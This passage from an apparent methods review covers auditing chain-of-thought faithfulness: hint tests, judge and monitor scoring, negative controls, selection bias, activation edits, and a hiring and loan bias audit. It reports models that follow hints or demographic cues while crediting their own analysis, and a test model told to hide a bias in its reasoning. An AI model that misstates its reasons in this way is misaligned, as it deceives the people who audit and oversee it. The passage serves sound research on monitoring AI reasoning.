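Other keywords produce false matches. The study used "consistent" to detect mentions of hints about the model's own earlier answer, but a model can write that option C is consistent with the data without referring to any earlier answer. Accidental matches are also more likely in long texts, which may partly explain why keyword searches find hints far more often in chains of thought than in final answers.

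### One set of answers, different scores

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Richard Young applied three scorers to the 10,276 answers that had switched to a hinted option in his companion study, *Lie to Me*. The first scorer was a set of 38 text patterns. The second, called the pipeline, used the same patterns but sent any answer that matched none of them to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows how often the pipeline and Sonnet classified answers as faithful.

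| Type of hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata that marks an answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading information | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For hints about someone's opinion, the pipeline and Sonnet disagreed in 885 cases, and in 883 of them the pipeline labeled the answer faithful while Sonnet labeled it unfaithful. In a typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrived at B. The pipeline labels this answer faithful because the words "professor suggested" match a pattern, while Sonnet labels it unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason.

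The scorers agreed on 56.5% of these answers. Given how often each one labeled an answer "faithful", they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.06, compared with 0.42 for grading hints.

The pipeline is lenient partly because of the order of its steps. According to *Lie to Me*, the panel had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint or only mentioned it. But the panel never saw answers that matched a pattern, so it couldn't correct a false match.

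Young considers both readings defensible. But Sonnet's question is the right one for an audit of stated reasons, because a stated reason is a causal claim. The model in the example chose B only after the professor's remark appeared, then credited its own analysis, so its explanation is misleading even though it names the professor.

Sonnet may still misjudge explanations, even when asked the right question. When one model wrote that an option fitted the "expected format", Sonnet treated this as a reference to the metadata hint, which seems generous. Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study how often either scorer was right. The paper also gives an overall rate of 74.4% for the patterns alone, but its rates for the five types of hint imply about 82%.

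Young recommends reporting the range of results from at least two scorers. For DeepSeek R1, the pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8% on the same answers. The 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39%, but differences in prompts and model versions may explain some of the gap between that figure and the other two.

### Model judges

A judge's results depend on how the auditor words the question. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave a judge explanations with known errors and tried three prompts. One asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, another defined three types of error, and the third also told the judge to look for a missing premise. Depending on the prompt, the judge detected between 31% and 90% of omissions.

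*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) compares a judge's labels with the researchers' own on 100 answers that had changed after a hint. The labels matched on 80% of the answers, but the judge missed many acknowledgements that the researchers had found. The researchers therefore repeated part of their analysis using only answers with no trace of the hint's wording, and their conclusions held. Keyword rules help here because an answer that neither the rules nor the judge flags is a fairly safe example of an omission.

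Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, wrote a judge prompt that separates the three uses of a feature. An answer counts as citing the professor only if it states that the professor's view led to the choice. The prompt's counterexamples include an answer that mentions the professor but picks another option, and one stating that the model would have picked B anyway. The judge must also quote the passages that support its verdict, so a person can check it quickly. In early experiments, changing the prompt raised or lowered the scores of all models by similar amounts. But Young's reversed rankings show that auditors can't assume scores will always shift together.

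### A negative control for the scorer

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they rely on what people tell them. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of water chlorination and safe storage in which parents reported 36% less diarrhoea in their children. Because parents might have under-reported diarrhoea to please the researchers, the researchers also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner drinking water shouldn't prevent. Parents reported no reduction in either, which made the diarrhoea result more credible.

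A control of this kind failed in a study of multiple sclerosis. Patients reported more broken arms, concussions and tonsillectomies in childhood than other people. None of these plausibly causes the disease, so the patients may have remembered their medical histories better. Better recall would also exaggerate the link with childhood infections, which the study was meant to measure.

An auditor can test a scorer in a similar way with an inert cue, meaning one that has no effect on the answer:

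1. Write a cue that resembles the real one but favours no answer, such as "A Stanford professor has read this question."
2. Run the model many times with and without the cue, and check that any difference in its answers is within the equivalence margin.
3. Generate new explanations with the inert cue present, and mix them with explanations from prompts that contain the real cue.
4. Count how often the scorer reports the inert cue as a reason.
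5. Read the explanations that the scorer flagged.

The last step is necessary because the model may have falsely claimed that the professor influenced it, or the judge may have misread a passing mention. The auditor can also ask the judge about a cue that was never in the prompt. If the explanation doesn't mention that cue either, a "yes" is the judge's mistake.

A judge that reports citations where there are none can change an audit's conclusions. Suppose an auditor treats a feature as cited when at least 30% of explanations give it as a reason. If the judge finds every real citation but also wrongly reports one in 25% of the explanations that don't cite the feature, a feature that only 7% of explanations cite will pass the threshold.

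The full procedure is adapted from epidemiology, but published work contains most of its parts. Siegel and colleagues compared mention rates for inserted words that did and didn't change the answer, though they counted any appearance of the word as a mention. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a control with no hint, in which the prompt told models to check the question for hints and state what they observed. A keyword search counted 150 of 220 answers (68.2%) as reporting a hint, and Mehta concluded that models told to look for hints will find them.

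But the keywords included "hint", "notice" and "observe", so an answer saying that the model noticed no hints would also have counted as a mention. Nobody checked the matches by hand, so the result doesn't show whether the models or the keywords were at fault. The 100% mention rate with a hint present in the main experiment is doubtful for the same reason, since it came from the same instruction and keywords.

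Chua and Evans counted false reports using a real cue, a professor's opinion. The opinion changed about 6% of a Gemini reasoning model's answers, and 68.2% of the changed answers credited the professor. But only 24.3% of all the answers that credited the professor had changed. In 1,000 questions, about 41 of the 60 changed answers would credit the professor, and so would nearly 130 of the 940 unchanged ones.

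Some of those 130 may be accurate, because the professor sometimes named the answer that the model already favoured and may have made the model more confident in it. An inert cue would remove this doubt. Chua and Evans added a neutral phrase, "Please answer this question:", which changed 1% to 4% of answers, but they used it to estimate noise rather than to test the judge.

Other work scores monitors, which are models used to detect from a chain of thought whether a cue influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a score introduced by Guan and colleagues in 2025. The score penalises a monitor for false alarms when the prompt contains no cue, or when it contains one but the monitored model doesn't give the suggested answer.

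This score leaves out inert cues, meaning those that don't change the model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) collected 30 responses with the cue and 30 without it, and kept a question only if the 95% confidence interval for the cue's effect was entirely above zero. *OwlSight* (2026) explains that an inert cue gives the monitor nothing meaningful to detect. Excluding these cues makes sense when measuring how often a monitor detects real influence, but they are needed to measure how often it reports influence that doesn't exist.

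The Beam researchers also scored the monitor on new responses, because choosing questions by their measured effect favours questions whose effects noise has exaggerated. The auditor likewise needs to check cues that seem inert on new responses, since a cue can look inert in a small sample by luck.

Passing the control doesn't prove the scorer is unbiased. Arnold and colleagues point out that parents in the water trial may have known that clean water should prevent diarrhoea but not ear infections. They would then have under-reported only diarrhoea, and the control would have missed this bias. Similarly, a judge may overestimate the influence of a professor's opinion, but not that of a page number, because it associates professors with persuasiveness. The inert cue therefore has to meet the comparability requirement, which *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* also sets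 for medical outcomes. It should be as noticeable as the real cue and sound like an equally plausible reason.

### Scoring only the correct answers

Even a perfect scorer gives a misleading rate if the explanations it scores are unrepresentative. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined 18 papers and found several selection rules. Some analyses used only correct answers. Others used only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, or only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

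To see what the first rule does, let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct, and let A be 1 if it responds appropriately to an edit. The gap is the rate of appropriate responses among correct answers minus the rate among all answers:

gap = E[AC] / P(C = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here Cov(A, C) is the covariance, E[AC] − E[A] × P(C = 1). It is positive if the model tends to respond appropriately on the same questions it answers correctly. The identity holds for any data, without assumptions about why A and C are related.

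Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. It responds appropriately to the edit on 70% of those 800 and on 40% of the other 200. That makes 560 + 80 = 640 appropriate responses, or 64% of all questions. An auditor who scored only the correct answers would report 70%, which is 6 percentage points too high. The formula gives the same difference, since the covariance is 0.56 − 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.048, and 0.048 / 0.80 = 0.06.

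The gap also equals the share of incorrect answers times the difference between the two rates, here 0.20 × 30 = 6 points. If the model had answered only half the questions correctly, the same difference would have produced a gap of 15 points. Scoring only correct answers therefore tends to inflate the scores of weaker models more.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems made of several linked steps. They changed one intermediate value, and a program calculated the new correct answer. These are the results for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, on 1,000 problems:

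| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The rate of appropriate responses is 58.1% (299/515) among correct answers and 50.7% (507/1,000) overall, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models with imperfect accuracy had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, and two of those gaps are compatible with zero.

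Difficulty explains part of the gap, since models answer easy problems correctly more often and also handle the edit better on them. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of steps that an edit could change. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or about 3.1 points, and the other 4.2 points arise within groups. This doesn't establish that difficulty caused the 42.8%. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 responded appropriately on 92% of problems with one such step and 32% of those with seven, but on 55% of those with eleven.

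The experiment includes a placebo condition (a sham edit). Pan and Pan use it to check the problems but don't report placebo results for individual models, although those results would help to interpret the 50.7%. GLM-5.3 solved only 51.5% of the original problems. A model that makes that many arithmetic mistakes would fail about half of the edited problems even if it never ignored an edit. If GLM-5.3 also solved about half of the placebo versions, the 50.7% would mostly reflect its arithmetic mistakes.

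Scoring only correct answers can also create a misleading association. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer either by following its written reasoning or by using a shortcut. Correct answers that didn't use the shortcut must have come from the reasoning, so among correct answers the two routes look negatively related even if they are unrelated overall. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. Pan and Pan show that it could in theory reverse the ranking of two models. They detected no shortcut use in their main experiments, but their detector would have missed a model that silently used a correct cue.

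One recommendation is to score every answer when the appropriate response is known for all of them. An auditor who has to exclude some answers should say which ones.

### Scoring only the answers that flipped

Hint tests usually score only the answers that switched to the hint. This leaves out cases where the hint made the model more confident without changing its answer, and it includes answers that would have switched without the hint. Repeated runs can show how many of the hinted answers the hint caused, but not which ones.

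Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and 50 of 100 with it. If the hint never makes the model switch away from that answer, it caused about 30 of the 50. Now suppose 25 of the 50 explanations credit the hint. All 25 could go with the 30 answers that the hint caused, for a mention rate of 83%. Or 20 of them could go with answers the model would have given anyway, leaving 5 out of 30, or 17%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that such a range can remain no matter how many responses researchers collect. It disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. The score from Guan and colleagues uses the upper end of the range, so it can make a monitor look better than it is.

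Selecting flipped answers also means researchers score each model on different questions. In Young's data, the number of cases per model ranged from 554 to 1,308. The pipeline found mentions in 97% of cases with an opinion hint but only 60% of those with a metadata hint. A model swayed mainly by opinion hints could therefore rank above one swayed mainly by metadata hints, even if both explain each type of hint equally well. Comparing models within one type of hint would reduce this problem.

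Arnold and colleagues describe a negative control for selection bias in a study of cholera vaccine in Haiti. The researchers recruited patients at treatment centres, where vaccinated people might have been more or less likely to turn up than unvaccinated people. To check for this bias, they ran a second study of patients whose diarrhoea wasn't cholera, and chose the comparison group in the same way. The vaccine appeared to prevent 58% of cholera cases (13% to 80%) and had no association with other diarrhoea, so selection bias probably didn't cause the result.

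An auditor could adapt this by applying her selection rule to sham edits. Suppose she changes the postcode in 1,000 applications, keeps the 60 whose decisions flip, and finds that 54 of their explanations don't cite the postcode. She then rewords the same 1,000 applications without changing their meaning, and 45 decisions flip. If she counted an explanation as unfaithful whenever it didn't cite the edit, she would find up to 45 failures among the reworded applications, where she changed no feature that an explanation could have cited. Changing the postcode flipped only about 15 more decisions than rewording did, so most of the 54 apparent omissions may be due to the model's sensitivity to wording.

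## Controls for edits to written reasoning and internal activations

The edits so far have all changed the input. An auditor can also edit a model's chain of thought or its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Suppose the hiring model writes "no forklift licence, so unsuitable" and then rejects the applicant. Adding a licence to the application tests whether the missing licence affected the decision, while changing the sentence in the chain of thought tests whether the decision depended on that sentence. Edits to reasoning and activations also have side effects, so they need controls too.

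### Editing the chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed four edits to written reasoning and tested them on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Researchers still use these edits, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026).

| Edit | Fault it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short and ask for the answer | The model settled on its answer before reasoning | The full chain changed under 10% of answers on three sets of science questions, but over 60% on algebra |
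| Insert a mistake and regenerate the rest | The same fault | Nearly the same ranking of the eight sets |
| Replace the chain with dots | The extra computation helps, whatever the text says | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword the start and regenerate the rest | The wording contains hidden information | Almost the same accuracy as before |

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

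Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases to look for hidden information, but a paraphrase is also a natural control for an inserted mistake. The auditor rewords the same sentence without changing its meaning, then regenerates the rest of the reasoning in the same way. She should also regenerate the rest with no edit, as a test-retest control. Suppose 40 of 100 answers change after a mistake, 15 after a paraphrase and 12 after plain regeneration. The content of the mistake then accounts for about 25 of the 40 changes.

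Deleting a reasoning step also shortens the text, so an auditor could adapt the sham edit by deleting a step of similar length that has no bearing on the answer and comparing the results. For edits to activations, researchers have compared changes at the positions of the reasoning with changes at the same number of positions elsewhere. They have also compared shifting activations in one direction with shifting them equally far in another.

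Even paraphrasing a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine open-weight models, including false facts and random characters. The models usually recovered from all of them, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphraser had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check". Normally 15.3% of sentences in a chain expressed doubt, but only 7.6% of those the models wrote after a paraphrase did. The models seem to have continued in the more confident style and checked their work less.

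The paraphrase was also a much larger edit than the other six, because it rewrote the whole chain up to that point while they affected only the latest step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) edited one step at a time and found that paraphrasing a step generally disturbed the outcome less than deleting it or replacing it with filler. An auditor should therefore paraphrase only the sentence that the target edit changes, and keep any words of doubt. Otherwise the control will have too large an effect, and the model will seem to depend less on its reasoning than it does.

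*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) limits side effects by making small random changes to the numbers in a reasoning step. It calls the step "decorative" if the changes have little effect on the answer. The wording hardly changes, but the model may respond to the error now in the sum.

### Answers that don't depend on the written reasoning

Sometimes the answer is predictable before the model has written any reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer using only its activations from just before the chain of thought. The probes had an AUC above 0.9 on most of the tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

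An answer may be predictable because the question is easy, not because the model has already settled on it. The researchers therefore pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote its reasoning, and flipped more than half of the answers. As a control, they pushed equally far in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. This flipped fewer answers, but the flip rate often levelled off near 50%. A model whose reasoning has broken down will guess, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time, so only flips beyond the control's rate are evidence about the probe's direction.

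The push could also have worked by changing the reasoning, which then changed the answer. In some cases the model generated false premises that supported its new answer. In others it generated correct premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the push changed the answer directly.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) disabled internal features. Disabling features active both with and without a chain of thought had a large effect on the answer, much larger than the effects of three control conditions. Disabling the features active only during the chain of thought added almost nothing to this effect.

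Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, built the control into their score. They replaced the activations at the reasoning's positions with ones from a run without reasoning, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell (R). They did the same at equally many random positions elsewhere in the prompt (E):

influence of the reasoning = max(0, R − E) / (R + E)

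If R is 0.6 and E is 0.2, the score is 0.5. In a pilot with eight prompts and a very small model, four scored zero and a logic problem scored highest, at 0.56. The researchers interpret a score near zero as a sign that the answer bypasses the reasoning. But the score is also zero if R is 0.6 and E is 0.7, even though the reasoning clearly mattered. For two of the four zeros, the researchers report that the control had a large effect at some layers, so those zeros are weak evidence of a bypass.

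Whether an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with task difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted single steps in the reasoning of three open-weight models. The models' answers tended to follow the corrupted step on tasks that were hard for them, but not on easy ones. A model may therefore rely on its written steps for a difficult diagnosis even if it doesn't for simple arithmetic.

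### Why a causal step may be an incomplete account

Jia and Mu distinguish a step that affects the answer from one that faithfully describes the model's computation. Suppose the hiring model writes "too little experience" about applicants from the north of the city but not about equally experienced ones from the south. If the auditor changes this sentence to "enough experience", the model offers an interview. The sentence was therefore a cause of the rejection, but the model wrote it partly because of the postcode. Editing the chain of thought can't reveal the postcode's effect, because it tests only the link from the reasoning to the answer. The auditor has to edit the application to test the link from the input to the reasoning.

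An edit can also cause the opposite error by making a model stop using a step that it normally uses. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, adds three-digit numbers. They changed 511 to 611 in a chain containing "511 + 30 = 541" and checked whether the model continued with 641. For this type of step, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time, which suggests that it mostly ignores what it has written.

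They then repeated the edit while fixing the model's attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. With patterns from unedited runs, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. Fixing any pattern might have caused the increase, so as a control they used patterns from other edited runs, and the rate was 14.7%. The model apparently shifts its attention away from a number that looks wrong, so in unedited reasoning it probably relies on this step much more than the edit alone suggests. The effect was mostly weaker for other steps.

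When Kang and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning after an edit, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73% of the 60 cases they read. An auditor who checked only the final answer would see no change and might conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant.

A paraphrase can't control for this reaction because it contains no mistake to notice. A closer control would put an equally obvious mistake in a side remark that doesn't affect the answer. This is an adaptation, but it would separate the effect of a wrong step from the effect of seeing any error.

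### Testing whether an explanation uses the cue

Editing a post hoc explanation can't change the answer it explains, but the computation that produces the explanation may still draw on what caused the answer. If an explanation leaves out a hint, the model may have used the hint without naming it, or may have generated a plausible explanation from the answer alone, and the text could be the same in both cases.

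Eftekharizadeh therefore looked at activations, using a cue whose effect was known. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the cue than without it. In a fourth model, which he added later, the increase was 29.7 points.

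The explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases in three of the four models, and in 6.4% in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. These rates may be slightly low because the explanations stopped after 48 tokens. Every model also had to explain the wrong option, even when it had resisted the cue. Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 16.7% of the cases where it had resisted it, but in only 3.1% of those where it had followed it.

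He then tested three kinds of evidence that researchers use to argue that a computation relies on a variable:

| Evidence | Procedure | Alternative explanation | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Disable or replace the model's components one at a time and find a few that carry most of the cue's effect | Those components matter for producing any text | Equally many components of the same kind from the same layers |
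| Transport | Copy activations from the run that gave the answer into the run that explains it, and see whether the explanation shifts | Any foreign activations would shift it | Activations from a run whose cue named a different option |
| Recoverability | Find a direction in the activations that reveals which option the cue named, then edit along it | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, and a random direction |

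The attribution result failed its control in the smallest of the three main models. The best components carried 1.85 times the effect of the matched set, below the required minimum of twice the effect.

For transport, he measured the shift as a fraction of the shift caused by changing the cue in the prompt. Copying activations from a run with the original cue gave 0.194, and copying them from a run with a different cue gave 0.189. The average, 0.19, is a generic effect of inserting activations from another run. The part that depends on which option the cue named is half the difference, (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025. He traced the generic effect to activations copied into the wrong positions. After he corrected this, the difference between the two kinds of copy was still indistinguishable from zero.

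### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

Recoverability gave the strongest case. In all three main models, the fitted directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in how the activations changed when the cue changed. To see whether the explanation used this information, Eftekharizadeh erased it. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, erasing replaces h with:

h − (h · v)v

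This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. He built two control directions. He fitted one with the same procedure after scrambling the labels that record which option each cue named. He drew the other at random from a distribution with the same pattern of variation as the activations. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue itself.

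| Direction erased | Shift in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.28% |
| Fitted to scrambled labels, three versions | 0.18%, 0.22%, 0.17% |
| Random with matched geometry, three versions | −0.10%, −0.03%, −0.07% |

The cue direction had a significantly larger effect than the random direction in all three versions, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it could come from the fitting procedure. The results did not meet the rule fixed in advance, which required the upper end of the confidence interval for this share to be below 50%. An auditor who used only the random direction as a control could have concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

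Erasing directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. If h = (3, 4), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes a component of length 3, and erasing (0, 1) removes one of length 4. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits. Erasing the scrambled direction produced edits 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as erasing the cue direction did, so a larger edit doesn't explain why the scrambled direction did so well.

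However, the scrambled control may be too strict. The procedure scrambles the labels but fits them to the same changes in activations, and nearly all the variation in those changes reflects which option the cue named. A mixture of those changes probably still lies in the part of the activations that encodes the cue. Erasing it could therefore remove some real information about the cue, which would violate the requirement that a control be irrelevant. The cue direction also had a significantly larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three versions.

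A failed control supports only "not established", partly because the explanation could use the cue through another layer, through several positions at once, or in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, layer 2 or 3. Layers that early may mostly record the words of the prompt, whether or not the explanation uses them there.

### The fourth model's partial pass

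The fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the two tests. Erasing the cue direction had no clear effect. The other test replaced the activations along that direction with their values from a run with a different cue. This shifted the explanation by 0.047% of the full effect (0.020% to 0.075%), and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of that shift. The result met the rule in all three versions, against both controls.

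But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random direction. If the shift grows in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit as large as the cue edit would have reproduced roughly half of the effect, which is close to the limit. Some imbalance is hard to avoid with this test because the cue direction was fitted to the same differences that the replacement copies.

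The model always had to explain the original wrong option, so the expert agreed with that answer under the original cue and disagreed with it under the new one. The explanation might have changed because of this disagreement rather than the particular option named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both alternatives.

An earlier result for the same model shows why he fixed the rules beforehand. Erasing the cue direction had a significant effect of 0.18% in a preliminary sample, but the estimate in the final sample was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

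### Random labels and random weights in earlier work

Scrambled labels have a precedent in research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible probe might simply memorise the words. They therefore created a control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task is the probe's selectivity:

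| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the more flexible one can learn random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

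*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random labels. Its method scored 74.5% on a random-label task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that identify each word could help a probe learn any labelling of words. Similarly, the scrambled direction may still contain information about the cue.

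The right way to scramble labels depends on which alternative explanation the control should rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would work when transplanted into another run. Activations early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at the same position the same random label, to measure how much a probe could learn from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, to check whether the probe could distinguish successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

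Randomised-weight checks apply the same idea to heat maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, gives the example of a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A map of how sensitive the output is to each input consists of w₁ and w₂, so randomising these weights should change the map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed this check. A second check retrains the model on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

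These checks can fail a method because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomised-weight check on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. It highlighted the relevant object in the trained model and gave a visibly different map in the random one. An image with a single object is a poor test because a map of its edges and a map of the model's reasons may mark the same place. For chest radiographs, an auditor could use images with an opacity on one side and a chest drain on the other.

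## Analysing an audit, with a worked example

An audit may test dozens of features on thousands of cases. The auditor then has to decide which flips are evidence about the model's reasons and which are noise. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its chain of thought as reasons. They had seven models screen 1,336 job applicants, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applicants.

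In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one because, it wrote, the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, but approved the other and wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio.

### How the published audit works

The audit is almost entirely automatic:

1. A language model reads 30 applications for each task and proposes features that might influence decisions. It never sees the audited models' answers.
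2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one that promotes the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
3. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for other changes that could affect the decision. The researchers drop the feature if fewer than 75% of the pairs are acceptable.
4. The audited model decides each version once.
5. Where the two decisions differ, another model checks whether the explanations cite the feature. If more than 30% do, the researchers drop the feature, because the model is being fairly open about it.
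6. A statistical test checks whether the remaining features push decisions in one direction.

The third step removed 42% of the features. For example, the editing model had made job applicants seem older by giving them extra jobs, which also made them more experienced.

### McNemar's test

The test in the last step is McNemar's. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and c the number in which it approves only the second. If the feature doesn't favour either version, each of these flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

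(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. Pairs with the same decision don't count because they provide no evidence about direction.

Arcuschin and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 approved the same applicants 3.7 percentage points more often with a minority religion than with a majority one (p = 0.0000009, 2,500 pairs). These figures imply that the decision flipped in favour of the minority religion in roughly 225 pairs and in favour of the majority religion in roughly 130.

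A single pair proves little, because 130 pairs flipped in the other direction. If those flips came from noise or wording, about 130 of the 225 flips that favour the minority religion probably did too. Each of the 225 then has only about a 42% chance (95/225) of being due to religion. The pair with the two readings of the debt-to-income ratio may therefore be a coincidence, although the imbalance across all the pairs is not.

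The paper's confidence interval for this effect, 0.4 to 7.0 points, is wide for such a small p-value. The researchers calculated it with a method for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing. A paired interval would run from about 2.2 to 5.2 points. The use of an unpaired method also explains why only 35 of the 52 effects they report have intervals that exclude zero, although all 52 passed a much stricter test.

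### Testing many features, and stopping early

After an initial check for features that Claude Sonnet 4 routinely cites, 84 loan features remained. If none of them had an effect, testing each at the 5% level would produce about four false positives. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature needed a p-value below 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

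They also tested each feature in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. Looking repeatedly creates another opportunity for false positives. An auditor who checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive. The O'Brien–Fleming rule prevents this by setting a much stricter threshold early on:

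threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the data used so far, z is the cut-off for the full dataset, in standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a final threshold of 0.0006, the threshold halfway through is about 0.000001. The researchers also stopped testing a feature when its chance of eventually reaching significance fell below 1%. Together, the two rules cut the cost by about a third.

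### What the audit found

The 52 effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. In the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The audit also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, and both Gemma models preferred loan applications in formal language.

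Some of the 52 effects are the same bias counted more than once, because the audit tested several versions of the same feature. In hiring, it signalled gender in six ways, and GPT-4.1's preference for women appears three times among the 52.

Of the 152 loan features that entered the audit of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers dropped 127 because the model cited them too often. Another 22 had no significant effect, which left three. The threshold makes little difference to most features, since only 8.2% had mention rates between 20% and 40% in the flipped pairs. But the rule is lenient towards the model, because the audit drops a feature that 35% of the explanations cite even though the other 65% don't mention it.

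The paper's definition also counts a dismissal as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". It had only three of the 52 effects, partly because it mentioned demographic details so often, so its low count isn't good evidence that it is less biased.

As a positive control, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applicants with a certain feature and to hide this in its reasoning. The audit detected 34 of 40 such biases. It also correctly dropped all 40 biases they told the model to state openly. But the researchers told the model to *always* approve or reject such applicants, so the test gives little evidence about whether the audit can detect a 3-point effect.

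### The missing sham edit

The audit has no sham edits and doesn't rerun unchanged applications as a baseline. These omissions are less serious than they would be in an audit based on flip rates. A model that is merely sensitive to wording should flip about equally often in both directions, and McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two. The same model also writes both versions, so many side effects of rewriting should cancel out.

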